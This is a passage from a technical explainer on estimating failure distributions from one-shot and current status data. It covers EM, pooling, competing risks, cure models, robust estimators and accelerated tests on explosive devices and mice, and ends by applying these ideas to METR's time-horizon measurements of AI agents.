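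Turnbull's procedure also covers truncation, where some units never enter the records. If a factory scraps every unit that fails in its first hour, the engineer's sample will contain no such failures. The E-step then adds the expected number of missing units, which Turnbull calls "ghosts", to each interval.

### Pooling neighbouring proportions

For current status data, the averaging that earlier gave F for Wellner's five units is a shortcut to the same answer. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues published it in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (1955), two decades before Turnbull's paper. The observed proportions in the example are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The estimates cannot decrease from one group to the next, so the engineer merges the groups with 0.4 and 0.3, which together have 7 failures in 20 units, or 0.35. The estimates are then 0.10, 0.35, 0.35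 and 0.80, the same as Turnbull's. If a merged proportion were lower than the one before it or higher than the one after it, the engineer would merge again.

This maximizes the likelihood because each group's log-likelihood has a single peak, at the group's observed proportion. Suppose the estimate of F(t₂) were strictly below that of F(t₃). Then either F(t₂) would be below 0.4 and could move up towards its peak, or F(t₃) would be above 0.3 and could move down towards its peak. Either move would raise the likelihood without breaking the order. The two estimates must therefore be equal at the maximum, and their best common value is the proportion in the combined group.

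The rule can be shown on a graph of the running total of failures against the running total of units, which has the points (0, 0), (10, 1), (20, 5), (30, 8) and (40, 16). A string stretched tightly underneath these points touches all of them except (20, 5), and the slopes of its segments are the estimates of F. Ayer and colleagues mention uses in biological assays and in a problem about proximity fuzes, which detonate a shell when it comes near its target.

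Neither method shows what happens between inspection points. F rises from 0.35 at t₃ to 0.80 at t₄, but Turnbull proved that the likelihood is the same however the rise is distributed in between. Halfway between t₃ and t₄, the survival probability could be anything from 0.20 to 0.65. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) widens such a range slightly by reserving a weight of 1/(n + 1) for the next unit, which might fail at any time. With 40 units, the range becomes 0.195 to 0.659. This is not a confidence interval, because it treats the estimates at t₃ and t₄ as exact.

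The fitted curve can also have an implausible shape. Paulon, Müller and Sal Y Rosas (2020), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bivariate Survival Regression for Current Status Data*, examined 1,832 follow-up visits by patients treated for gonorrhoea or chlamydia. The estimated curves for new infections and symptoms were flat for a long stretch in the middle, which they considered clinically implausible. In their simulation of 200 patients, the estimator put most of the probability near the two ends of the data, although the true distribution had a group in the middle. But the simulated patients tended to visit soon after their symptoms began, so inspection was not independent of T. Violating that assumption may have contributed as much to the error as the estimator did.

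### How quickly the estimates improve

In the four-point example, many units share each inspection point. When inspection times vary continuously, each unit has its own, so the estimate at t must rely on data from units inspected at nearby times. This leads to the cube-root rate mentioned earlier, n^(−1/3), which Groeneboom and Wellner proved in 1992.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. The number of units in a window of width h around t is proportional to nh, so the proportion that failed has a random error of about 1/√(nh). F also changes across the window by an amount proportional to h, which adds a systematic error. Widening the window reduces the random error but increases the systematic one. The two balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/3), and both errors are then proportional to n^(−1/3) as well. Pooling sets the windows automatically, since they are the flat stretches of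 the estimate.

Smoothing with a weighted average centred on t can improve on this if F has no sudden jumps or bends. The fraction failed is slightly below F(t) among units inspected just before t and slightly above it among units inspected just after, so the two errors nearly cancel. The remaining systematic error is proportional to h². Systematic and random error now balance at a wider window, with h proportional to n^(−1/5), and the total error falls to order n^(−2/5). *Maximum Smoothed Likelihood Estimation and Smoothed Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Groeneboom, Jongbloed and Witte, 2010) proves this rate for two methods, one that smooths the data before maximizing the likelihood and one that smooths the pooled estimate afterwards. The methods have equal variance but different biases, and neither is better in every case.

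Smoothing also gives F a usable slope, which is needed to calculate the hazard. The unsmoothed estimate in the 40-unit example would imply a hazard of zero between t₂ and t₃ only because two proportions came out in the wrong order. The slope is harder to estimate than F, and the same kind of balancing gives it an error of n^(−2/7) if the curve is sufficiently smooth.

| Quantity and method | Typical error | Units needed to halve the error | Units needed to cut it to a tenth |
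|---|---|---|---|
| F at the points of a fixed grid | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| F at any time, smoothed | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| F at any time, pooled only | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Hazard at any time, smoothed | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 3,162 times |

The ordinary rate in the first row applies when the number of inspection points stays fixed as the number of units grows. Maathuis and Hudgens (2009) explain in *Nonparametric inference for competing risks current status data* that if F rises from each grid point to the next, then with enough units the observed proportions will almost certainly be in increasing order. No pooling is then needed, and each estimate is an ordinary proportion with an ordinary standard error. Ten units per point are far too few, because the standard error near F = 0.35 is about 0.15 and reversals like 0.4 followed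 by 0.3 are common. With 1,000 units per point, the standard error would be about 0.015.

The grid affects confidence intervals too. On a fixed grid, the errors are approximately normal in large samples, and standard methods such as the bootstrap work. With continuous inspection times, the errors follow Chernoff's distribution, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is not a valid 95% interval. Maathuis and Hudgens recommend intervals based on likelihood ratios in that case.

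A grid that arises only from rounding needs more care. In an American health survey, interviewers recorded women's menopausal status but grouped their ages. A woman interviewed at 30.7 appears in the data as 32.5, the midpoint of her age group, although she might have reached menopause between those ages. With grouped ages, the analyst can estimate only a weighted average of F over each group. An evaluator who groups AI tasks into broad length bands gets the same kind of average.

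### The cause of failure

The discussion so far has not distinguished between causes of failure. But one-shot devices commonly have several components, and *Power divergence approach for one-shot device testing under competing risks* (2020) notes that the device fails if any one of them fails. An airbag might fail because its igniter has corroded or because its propellant has degraded. Statisticians call these competing risks, since whichever cause acts first prevents the other from being observed.

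If an examination after the test reveals the cause of each failure, the likelihood needs only a small change. Let Fₖ(t) be the probability that a unit has failed by t from cause k. A failure from cause k contributes Fₖ(t), and a survivor contributes 1 minus the sum of all the Fₖ(t). One could also estimate each Fₖ separately by pooling, counting failures from other causes as survivors. Groeneboom, Maathuis and Wellner (2008), in *Current Status Data with Competing Risks*, call this the naive estimator. It converges at the same n^(−1/3) rate as the joint estimate from the full likelihood, but its mean squared error was larger in their simulations, and the separate estimates can add up to more than 1.

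EM is most useful when some causes are unknown, perhaps because the explosion destroyed the evidence. Suppose the two causes act independently at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂. The device then fails at the total rate λ₁ + λ₂, and the probability that it has failed by t from cause 1 is

F₁(t) = [λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)] × [1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)].

The last factor is the probability of failure from either cause. Dividing by it gives the probability that a failure of unknown cause was due to cause 1:

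P(cause 1 | failed by t) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

The inspection time cancels out, so the answer is the same whether the failure is found early or late. It would depend on the inspection time if one hazard rose with age while the other stayed constant.

The E-step assigns this fraction of each unexplained failure to cause 1 and the rest to cause 2. It also fills in the expected operating time of each failed unit, using the formula for a single constant rate with λ = λ₁ + λ₂. A survivor's operating time is simply t. The M-step is

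new λₖ = failures assigned to cause k / total operating time of all units up to failure or inspection.

In *EM algorithm for one-shot device testing with competing risks under exponential distribution*, Balakrishnan, So and Ling (2015) developed an EM algorithm for this model that also covers tests under accelerated conditions.

Suppose 30 of 100 devices fail by time 10. The igniter caused 12 of the failures, the propellant caused 6, and 12 are unexplained. The total rate is 0.0357, as in the earlier example with three failures in ten. If EM starts by assigning half of the unexplained failures to the igniter, the igniter's share of all 30 becomes (12 + 6)/30 = 0.60. Further steps give 0.64 and 0.656, and the share converges to 2/3. The estimated rates are therefore 0.0238 for the igniter and 0.0119 for the propellant.

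The igniter's share of the 18 explained failures is also two thirds. The other 12 failures contribute to the total rate but add no information about how to divide it among causes. EM assumes that they have the same mixture of causes as the explained failures, which would be wrong if, say, propellant failures usually destroyed the evidence. If all 30 causes were unknown, only the total rate would be identified. Every division of it would have the same likelihood, so EM would return whatever share the analyst started with.

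If an engineer replaces the igniter with a perfect one, the prediction that devices will then fail at rate λ₂ assumes that the causes of failure are independent. One-shot data can't test this assumption, even with complete records of cause, because nobody sees when the second cause would have acted. If damp air causes both corrosion and propellant decay, the devices saved by the new igniter may soon fail anyway. Similarly, an evaluator can count how many of an AI agent's runs ended in a tool error without knowing how many of those runs would have succeeded otherwise.

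EM can also estimate the Fₖ without assuming constant rates, by assigning each unit to a combination of interval and cause. In *Uniform Convergence Rate of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Malov (2019) considers this version too slow and recommends methods related to the taut-string picture.

### Whether a unit can fail at all

Some units may never fail from the cause under study. For example, an airbag with a perfectly sealed igniter will never corrode. Medical statisticians call models that include such units cure models, because in medicine the units may be patients whose treatment worked. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, distinguishes immunity to every cause from immunity to one cause. A sealed igniter makes an airbag immune only to corrosion, because the propellant can still degrade.

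Let q be the share of units that are susceptible, meaning that they will fail eventually, and suppose that they fail at a constant rate λ. The survivors at time t are the immune units, a share 1 − q of the original group, together with the susceptible units that have not failed yet, a share qe^(−λt). The probability that a survivor is susceptible is therefore

w = qe^(−λt) / (1 − q + qe^(−λt)).

With q = 0.6 and λt = 1, this is 0.221/0.621, or about 0.36. Surviving the test therefore lowers the probability that a unit is susceptible from 60% to 36%. A unit that failed was certainly susceptible.

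The E-step calculates w for each survivor. In the M-step, each survivor counts as a fraction w of a susceptible unit. If r of n units failed by a common inspection time,

new q = [r + (n − r)w] / n,

and, with A again standing for the expected lifetime of a failed unit,

new λ = [r + (n − r)w] / [rA + (n − r)w(t + 1/λ)].

When w = 1, the second formula becomes the one for a group with no immune units. With three failures among ten units and starting values of q = 0.6 and λt = 1, the first cycle changes q to 0.55. *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) uses the same technique in a more general model, where replacing the hidden label with its expected value turns the M-step into an ordinary weighted analysis. *Efficient Estimation of Mixture Cure Frailty Model for Clustered Current Status Data* (2019) gives each tooth a hidden label and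 adds a frailty, an unobserved multiplier of the failure rate that all of one person's teeth share.

The algorithm runs smoothly even when the data cannot support its answer. With one inspection point, the data determine only F(t) = q(1 − e^(−λt)). A failure fraction of 30% fits every row of this table exactly:

| Susceptible share, q | λt | Failed by t | Predicted failures by 3t |
|---|---|---|---|
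| 30% | Infinite: they fail at once | 30% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 1.386 | 30% | 39.4% |
| 60% | 0.693 | 30% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0.357 | 30% | 65.7% |

As with the Weibull curve at a single inspection point, the EM estimate depends on the starting values, and testing more units would not provide evidence for one row over another.

Later inspections are the most direct way to tell the possibilities apart. If 60% of units are susceptible, the failure fraction should level off near 60% once λt reaches about 3, when 95% of the susceptible units have failed. In the third row of the table, λt reaches 3 at a little over four times the original inspection time. If every unit is susceptible, the fraction will keep climbing towards 100%.

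In a large sample, an inspection at 3t would already distinguish the rows, provided that the susceptible units have a constant hazard. In a small sample, it may not. For example, three of the ten devices fired at time 10 failed, as did seven of the ten fired at time 30. The best fit to these twenty outcomes has no immune units, but a model in which a quarter of devices are immune has a likelihood about 88% as high, so the data barely distinguish the two models.

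The requirements are stricter if the analyst doesn't assume a curve for the susceptible units. The observed fraction is q multiplied by the fraction of susceptible units that have failed, and any q at or above the last observed value of F will fit. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether the form of the model allows a unique answer from the question of whether the study followed its subjects for long enough to find it. Measured differences between units can help with the first question, but they don't remove the need for late inspections. For example, if storage temperature affects how fast igniters corrode and the quality of the seal affects whether they can corrode, the analyst can use the two patterns to separate λ from q.

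A plateau in the data does not prove immunity. Sanyal points out that inferring immunity also requires assumptions about what happens after observation ends. Units that fail at a hundredth of the usual rate would produce almost the same plateau, and an engineer who called them immune would wrongly predict their behaviour over a longer period. For AI tasks, immunity is an extreme case of unequal difficulty, in which some tasks contain nothing that the agent could get wrong.

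Another type of cure model, the promotion time model, replaces the yes-or-no label with a count. Each unit carries a random number of hidden flaws and fails when the first one takes effect. If the count has a Poisson distribution with mean θ, a share e^(−θ) of units have no flaws and are immune. An immune share of 40% corresponds to an average of 0.92 flaws per unit. *A Bayesian promotion time cure model with current status data* (2024) fits this model to one-shot records.

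### Regression with hidden Poisson counts

Poisson counts are also useful when nobody believes that the hidden flaws exist. Engineers often want to know how failure depends on measured characteristics, such as storage temperature. They commonly assume proportional hazards, which means that a characteristic x multiplies the hazard by e^(βx) at every age. The baseline hazard, which applies when x = 0, can have any shape. Maximizing the likelihood directly is difficult because the analyst has to estimate β together with the baseline, which may need a separate parameter for every inspection time.

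Zeng, Mao and Lin (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Semiparametric Transformation Models with Interval-Censored Data*, solved this by inventing suitable hidden data. Let hₖ be the amount that the baseline adds to the cumulative hazard at inspection time tₖ. For unit i, imagine a Poisson count Wᵢₖ at each of these times, with mean hₖe^(βxᵢ). The probability that all of the counts up to time t are zero is

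exp[−e^(βxᵢ) × (sum of hₖ for tₖ ≤ t)],

which is exactly the unit's survival probability under proportional hazards. A survivor at t can therefore be treated as a unit whose counts up to t are all zero, and a failure as a unit with at least one positive count. The likelihood is unchanged.

In the E-step, a survivor's counts up to its inspection time are zero. A failed unit's expected count at each time up to its inspection is

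hₖe^(βxᵢ) / (1 − the unit's current survival probability at inspection).

After inspection, the expected count for any unit is just its mean, hₖe^(βxᵢ). The M-step has a formula for every part of the baseline:

new hₖ = (sum of the expected counts at tₖ) / (sum of e^(βxᵢ) over all units).

One step of Newton's method then updates β. Only β needs Newton's method, so the algorithm never inverts a matrix with a row for every inspection time. Zeng and colleagues advise trying several starting values for β.

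The simplest case, ten units with three failures at t = 10 and no measured characteristics, shows how much the choice of hidden data matters. There is one parameter, h, which equals 10λ under a constant hazard, and a full cycle is

new h = 0.3h / (1 − e^(−h)).

Starting from h = 0.5, the Poisson version gives values of 0.381, 0.361 and 0.357 in its first three cycles. It reaches the rate of 0.0357 in those three cycles, whereas EM with hidden lifetimes took 14 steps from the same start. The Poisson version is faster because a survivor's count is known to be zero, while its lifetime has to be estimated.

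Zeng and colleagues proved that the error in β shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, while the error in the baseline shrinks only at n^(−1/3). Comparing the failure rates of two groups of units can therefore take far fewer tests than estimating either group's curve, as long as the ratio of their hazards is constant. To estimate the standard error of β, they fix β at slightly different values, refit the baseline each time and measure how quickly the likelihood falls. Their method also allows for frailty, which requires the E-step to average over the hidden multiplier as well as the counts.

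The same construction extends to units that have already failed when the test begins. *A proportional hazards model for interval-censored data subject to instantaneous failures* (Withana Gamage, Chaudari and colleagues, 2018) gives each unit one more Poisson count, and a positive value means the unit failed at time zero. This requires knowing which units had failed at the start. If the only check is a destructive test at age ten, a unit that never worked looks the same as one that failed the day before the test.

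## Simulations and physical tests of the estimators

All of these estimators need data on failures, but well-made devices rarely fail. An airbag can sit in a car for years, so a short test at ordinary temperatures might end with every unit still working. Engineers therefore run accelerated tests, in which they raise the temperature, voltage or humidity so that units fail sooner. They then fit a formula that links the failure rate to the stress and use it to calculate the rate in normal use. In a constant-stress test each unit stays at one stress level, and in a step-stress test the level rises at set times. Balakrishnan, Ling and So (2021) explain in *Accelerated Life Testing of One-shot Devices* that the rate for normal use is an extrapolation with either design.

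### Ninety devices at three temperatures

The ten devices with three failures in the earlier examples come from an accelerated test of 90 electro-explosive devices, which use an electric current to set off a powder. The testers fired ten devices at each combination of three temperatures and three inspection times, and 48 failed. The table gives the failures in each cell, with the number expected under the fitted model in brackets.

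| Temperature | Time 10 | Time 20 | Time 30 | Fitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 3 (2.3) | 3 (4.0) | 7 (5.3) | 0.0255 |
| 45 °C | 1 (3.4) | 5 (5.6) | 7 (7.1) | 0.0410 |
| 55 °C | 6 (4.8) | 7 (7.3) | 9 (8.6) | 0.0657 |

Balakrishnan and Ling assumed a constant hazard at each temperature w, with the link

λ = a₀e^(a₁w).

The maximum likelihood estimates are a₀ = 0.00487 and a₁ = 0.0473, so each 10 °C increase multiplies the failure rate by about 1.6. The expected counts are close enough to the observed ones that the data give no reason to reject the model. The testers fired no devices at the normal operating temperature of 25 °C, but the formula gives a failure rate of 0.0159 there, with a mean life of 62.9 and a probability of 0.853 of surviving to time 10.

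The information formula for a constant hazard gives a 95% interval of about 27 to 147 for the mean life at 25 °C. Seven-eighths of the variance behind that interval comes from uncertainty about the slope, a₁. If the testers had instead fired all 90 devices at 25 °C, at the same three times, they would have expected only 24 failures, half as many as with acceleration, but the interval would have been narrower, at about 42 to 94. Acceleration would have narrowed the interval only if a test at 25 °C produced about five failures or fewer.

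These intervals are also valid only if the link is correct. Chemists often use the Arrhenius formula, in which the logarithm of the rate is a linear function of one divided by the absolute temperature. Fitted to the same 90 devices, it gives a mean life of about 66 at 25 °C, so the choice between the two formulas hardly matters over a gap of ten degrees. A bigger danger is that a different process causes the failures at 25 °C, such as slow corrosion from damp that a hot chamber would dry out. No formula fitted to the hot devices would reveal this.

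### EM and Bayesian estimates

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true parameters, generates thousands of artificial data sets and measures how far each method's estimates are from the true values. Balakrishnan and Ling used simulations to compare EM with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing which values the engineer considered plausible before the test. They concluded that EM is good for devices of low and moderate reliability and the Bayesian method for highly reliable ones.

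A small calculation shows why one would expect this. Suppose an engineer fires ten units at a single inspection point to estimate the probability of failure. If r units fail, the maximum likelihood estimate, which EM would find, is r/10. If the engineer's prior carries the same weight as ten earlier units with one failure, the Bayesian estimate is (r + 1)/20. The typical errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points.

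| True failure probability | Chance of no failures in ten | Typical error, maximum likelihood | Typical error, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 35% | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 3% | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| 70% | below 0.01% | 14.5 | 30.9 |

The Bayesian estimate does better in the upper rows because the prior is roughly right there. If the batch has decayed and 70% of units fail, the same prior lowers the average estimate to 40%. So when a Bayesian method does better in a simulation of reliable devices, that result also depends on how closely its prior matches the simulated failure rate.

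Maximum likelihood also fails when no unit fails, because it estimates a failure rate of zero and an infinite mean life. EM never converges in this case, since each step adds the inspection time t to the estimated mean life. In *The Bayesian approach for highly reliable electro-explosive devices using one-shot device testing*, Fan and colleagues (2009) tried three kinds of prior for tests with very few failures or none. Balakrishnan, So and Ling, in *A Bayesian Approach for One-Shot Device Testing with Exponential Lifetimes*, extended the method to competing risks, where they had to approximate the estimates by random sampling.

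### One bad cell in nine

In both comparisons, every unit follows the assumed model. In a real test, one oven may have run cold or one box of devices may have come from a different factory. In their 2018 paper on robust estimators, Balakrishnan and colleagues studied what happens when one of the nine cells does not fit the model.

Their estimators solve an equation of the form

sum over cells of (observed − expected failures) × (slope of F) × [F^(γ − 1) + (1 − F)^(γ − 1)] = 0,

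where the slope is the rate at which F changes with the parameter, and γ is a number that the analyst chooses. With γ = 0 the solution is the maximum likelihood estimate. The factor in square brackets is then 4 in a cell where F is 50% and 101 in a cell where F is 1%, so a surprising failure in a cell that should have almost none has a large influence. With γ = 1 the factor is 2 everywhere, and the method reduces to least squares on the observed proportions. Values in between are a compromise.

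The researchers simulated 10,000 tests with the same temperatures and times as the real one and 20 devices per cell. In the cell at 35 °C and time 10, they gave the devices longer lifetimes than the model allows. Maximum likelihood had the smallest errors when these lifetimes departed slightly from the model, but estimators with a large γ did better when the departure was large.

One setting in the simulations has a₀ = 0.004 and a₁ = 0.05, which gives a true mean life of 71.6 at 25 °C. If a₀ is 0.001 in the bad cell, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean life tends to about 88 as the test gets larger, and the robust estimate with γ = 1 tends to about 83. The robust estimator therefore removes only about a third of the bias. With no bad cell, its variance in this design is only about 3% higher than that of the maximum likelihood estimator, so an engineer would need about 3% more devices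 for the same precision.

Adding devices shrinks the standard error but does not remove the bias. In large contaminated samples, Balakrishnan and colleagues' test rejected the true hypothesis that a₁ = 0.05 far more often than the intended 5% of the time. A large γ reduced the excess rejections but did not eliminate them.

In *Robust estimation based on one-shot device test data under log-normal lifetimes*, Balakrishnan and Castilla (2022) report errors for a different lifetime curve, the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. They simulated tests at stress levels 30, 40 and 50 and estimated the mean life at level 15. They contaminated the data by changing the parameter that sets the spread of the lifetimes. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true mean life, with 100 devices in each test group.

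| Reliability of devices | Clean data, maximum likelihood | Clean data, γ = 0.6 | Contaminated, maximum likelihood | Contaminated, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 33% | 65% | 53% |
| Moderate | 32% | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| High | 34% | 35% | 41% | 37% |

Even with clean data and the right curve, the estimates miss by about a third on average, mostly because of the extrapolation. The robust estimator is almost as accurate as maximum likelihood here, but with clean data and 50 low-reliability devices per group, its average error in mean life was 218%, compared with 80% for maximum likelihood. A few very large estimates can dominate this average because mean life has no upper limit. For the probability of surviving to time 60, the two methods had nearly the same error, at 27% and 26%.

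Contamination degraded the confidence intervals more than the estimates. For moderately reliable devices, the standard 90% interval for that survival probability contained the true value in 84% of clean data sets with 100 devices per group. With contamination, it contained the true value in 54% of data sets with 50 devices per group and 48% with 100. Setting γ to 0.6 raised the 48% to 57%. Mondal (2024) builds the same robust measure into a Bayesian method, which lets an analyst use prior knowledge and still limit the influence of outlying cells.

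### Mice, tumours and a change of sign

Balakrishnan and colleagues also applied their estimators to two experiments on mice at the US National Center for Toxicological Research. The first, known as ED01, began in 1974 with 24,000 female mice. The analysis covers 3,355 of them, which either received a high dose of the carcinogen 2-AAF or served as controls. The researchers sorted the mice into those sacrificed, those that died without a tumour and those that died with one, over periods ending at 12, 18 and 33 months. They modelled the two kinds of death as competing risks with constant rates, and assumed that 2-AAF multiplies each rate by e raised to some power, which is positive if 2-AAF increases the rate.

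| γ | Power for death without a tumour | Power for death with a tumour | Mean life, controls (months) | Mean life, dosed mice (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | −0.128 | 0.256 | 117 | 118 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.329 | 105 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.264 | 108 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 105 | 104 |
| 0.7 | −0.067 | 0.237 | 107 | 105 |
| 1 | −0.120 | 0.010 | 105 | 114 |

The estimated effect on deaths without a tumour changes sign twice as γ increases. Balakrishnan and colleagues prefer values of γ from 0.1 to 0.7 because the estimates there fit the expectation that a carcinogen should shorten life. This is a weak reason to choose an estimator, because that expectation is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

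The sign changes because the difference between dosed mice and controls reverses in the third period. In the first period, 28% of the dosed mice in the table died without a tumour, against 15% of the controls. The figures were 9% and 5% in the second period and 10% and 21% in the third. The model allows only one ratio for all three periods, so the sign of the estimated effect depends on how much weight the estimator gives to each. The estimated effect on deaths with a tumour is always positive, but it jumps between about 0.25 and 0.01 as γ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, probably because the numerical search sometimes stopped short of the best value.

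A more serious problem with treating these as one-shot data is that the inspection time is probably not independent of T. The share of control mice that had died was 21% in the first period's row, 6% in the second and 30% in the third. The probability of having died by a given age cannot fall as age increases, and with 145 and 830 mice in the first two rows, the drop from 21% to 6% is not chance. Each row probably contains the mice whose records ended in that period, so a mouse that died in month 8 is in the first row even if it was due to be sacrificed in month 33. A robust estimator would not correct this dependence, because it affects every cell.

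The second experiment gave mice benzidine dihydrochloride at 60 or 400 parts per million. Here all the estimators agree on the direction. The higher dose multiplies the rate of death with a tumour by about 12 under maximum likelihood and by about 9 with γ = 1. (The mean lifetimes printed with these estimates are unreliable. At the low dose, the mean time to death with a tumour is given as 5,472 months, which implies less than one such death in the experiment, and there were seven.)

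In the benzidine experiment, researchers also examined mice sacrificed on schedule, which gives true current status data on tumours. Among females on the lowest dose, they found tumours in 1 of 72 mice at about 9 months, 3 of 48 at 14 months and 18 of 36 at about 19 months. At a constant rate that gave half the mice tumours by 19 months, about 21 of the 72 would have had them by 9 months. The hazard evidently rises steeply with age, and Ling used a Weibull curve for the tumour data.

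### The wrong lifetime curve

The choice of curve is harder to settle for the 90 devices. Balakrishnan and Castilla refitted the data with a log-normal lifetime model, in which the hazard rises and then falls. This model has two more parameters than the constant-hazard model, but the observed failures are only about 1.2 times as probable under its published estimates. The two fits give the following results at 25 °C.

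| At 25 °C | Constant hazard | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving to time 10 | 85% | 84% |
| Surviving to time 30 | 62% | 59% |
| Surviving to time 100 | 20% | 26% |
| Surviving to time 300 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Median life | 43.6 | 40.9 |
| Mean life | 62.9 | 111.2 |

The curves nearly agree up to time 30, the last inspection, and on the median life. The means differ by almost a factor of two because the mean depends on a few very long lives that nobody observed. Balakrishnan and Castilla's confidence interval for the mean runs from 5 to 2,345. An engineer who needs to know whether devices will work at time 10 can use either curve, but the data can't give a reliable estimate of the mean life.

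The robust estimators are of little help in detecting a wrongly assumed constant hazard. With a constant-hazard model, the estimated mean life stays between 62.6 and 62.9 as γ varies from 0 to 4. That stability shows that no single cell dominates the fit, but it is no evidence about whether the hazard is constant.

Only physical tests can show which lifetime curve real devices follow. A simulation shows an estimator's bias, its spread, how often its intervals contain the truth, and how much a chosen kind of contamination disturbs it, but only for lifetimes that follow the curve the researcher programmed. An estimator that assumes log-normal lifetimes or a constant hazard will work in a simulation built on the same assumption. Researchers can also simulate from one curve and fit another to find out how much error the wrong assumption causes.

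One response is to avoid assuming a particular lifetime curve. Zhu and Balakrishnan (2022), in *One-shot device test data analysis using non-parametric and semi-parametric inferential methods*, instead apply EM to hidden failure intervals, much as Turnbull did. For accelerated tests they also assume proportional hazards, because without some link between temperatures, devices tested at higher temperatures would provide no estimate for 25 °C. The estimated curve stops at the last inspection time, so it gives no mean life unless nearly every unit has failed by then.

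Testers could distinguish the constant-hazard and log-normal curves directly by keeping 50 devices at 25 °C until time 300 and then firing them. The constant-hazard fit predicts that none or one would still work, and the log-normal fit predicts about four. The test would take ten times as long as the longest one in the original experiment, and accelerated testing is meant to avoid such delays.

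## AI task data: reading a failure rate from task length

Two quite different lifetime curves fitted the 90 devices about equally well. Similarly, AI agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and several curves fit this decline. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from these curves about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task.

### How METR constructs the time horizon

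For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a skilled person between about one second and 30 hours. Examples include identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster (8 hours). METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human time. It then ran each AI agent about eight times per task and scored every run as a success or a failure.

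To summarize an agent's results, METR fits a curve for the probability of success at a task with human time t:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success declines around that point. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β, so the odds halve when β is 1. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because the logarithm of the odds is linear in the logarithm of t.

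Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, makes a convenient example. Jacob Hilton ran METR's code for an essay, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, and obtained this line for the model, with t in minutes:

log-odds of success = 4.13 − 0.70 log₂ t.

The log-odds are zero when log₂ t is 5.9, which gives a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. The slope is 0.70/ln 2, or 1.01. The curve predicts 80% success at 15 minutes, 33% at two hours and 11% at eight hours.

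In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success probability p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), calculated from the same curve rather than measured separately. As a result, getting better at tasks it usually fails can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because improvement on long tasks makes the whole curve shallower, as METR (2026) explains in another note on the method's limitations.

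### Task length as the inspection point

If METR ran each task once, its results would be current status data with task length as the inspection point, and the likelihood would be the same as for the airbags. METR maximizes this likelihood, but because many of its tasks come in families of similar tasks, it weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

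The match is looser in other respects. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six runs per task. The fit uses only the fraction of runs that succeeded, so it does not account for whether six runs of one task tend to agree.

Human time also differs from the agent's running time. When agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. A hazard estimated from these data is a rate per minute of human work, so converting it to a rate per hour of running time requires knowing the agent's speed. For example, an agent with a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of one hour has 0.69 failures per hour of human work. If it does an hour of human work in 15 minutes, it has 2.8 failures per hour of running time.

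Some tasks have no specific moment of failure. METR's eight-hour machine-learning tasks have continuous scores, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that scores just below that average fails, even if it made no identifiable mistake.

### A half-life for AI agents

If an agent has a constant hazard per human-minute, as Ord proposed in May 2025, its probability of success is

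p(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This answers a natural question about time horizons, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

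Ord judged that this curve fits METR's results about as well as the log-logistic curve, though it uses one parameter per agent instead of two. He took this as indirect support for his view of a task as a chain of steps, and as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He said the idea still needed a formal statistical test.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon tests whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50% horizon of 59 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. Across models, METR found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, while a constant hazard implies about three times. So the agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Part of this discrepancy came from METR's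 method. Until March 2026, its fit penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

METR's definition of a task also doesn't fit the Monday-and-Tuesday argument well. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are meant to consist of connected steps, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. In such work, the chance of failing at a late step may depend on what happened at the earlier ones.

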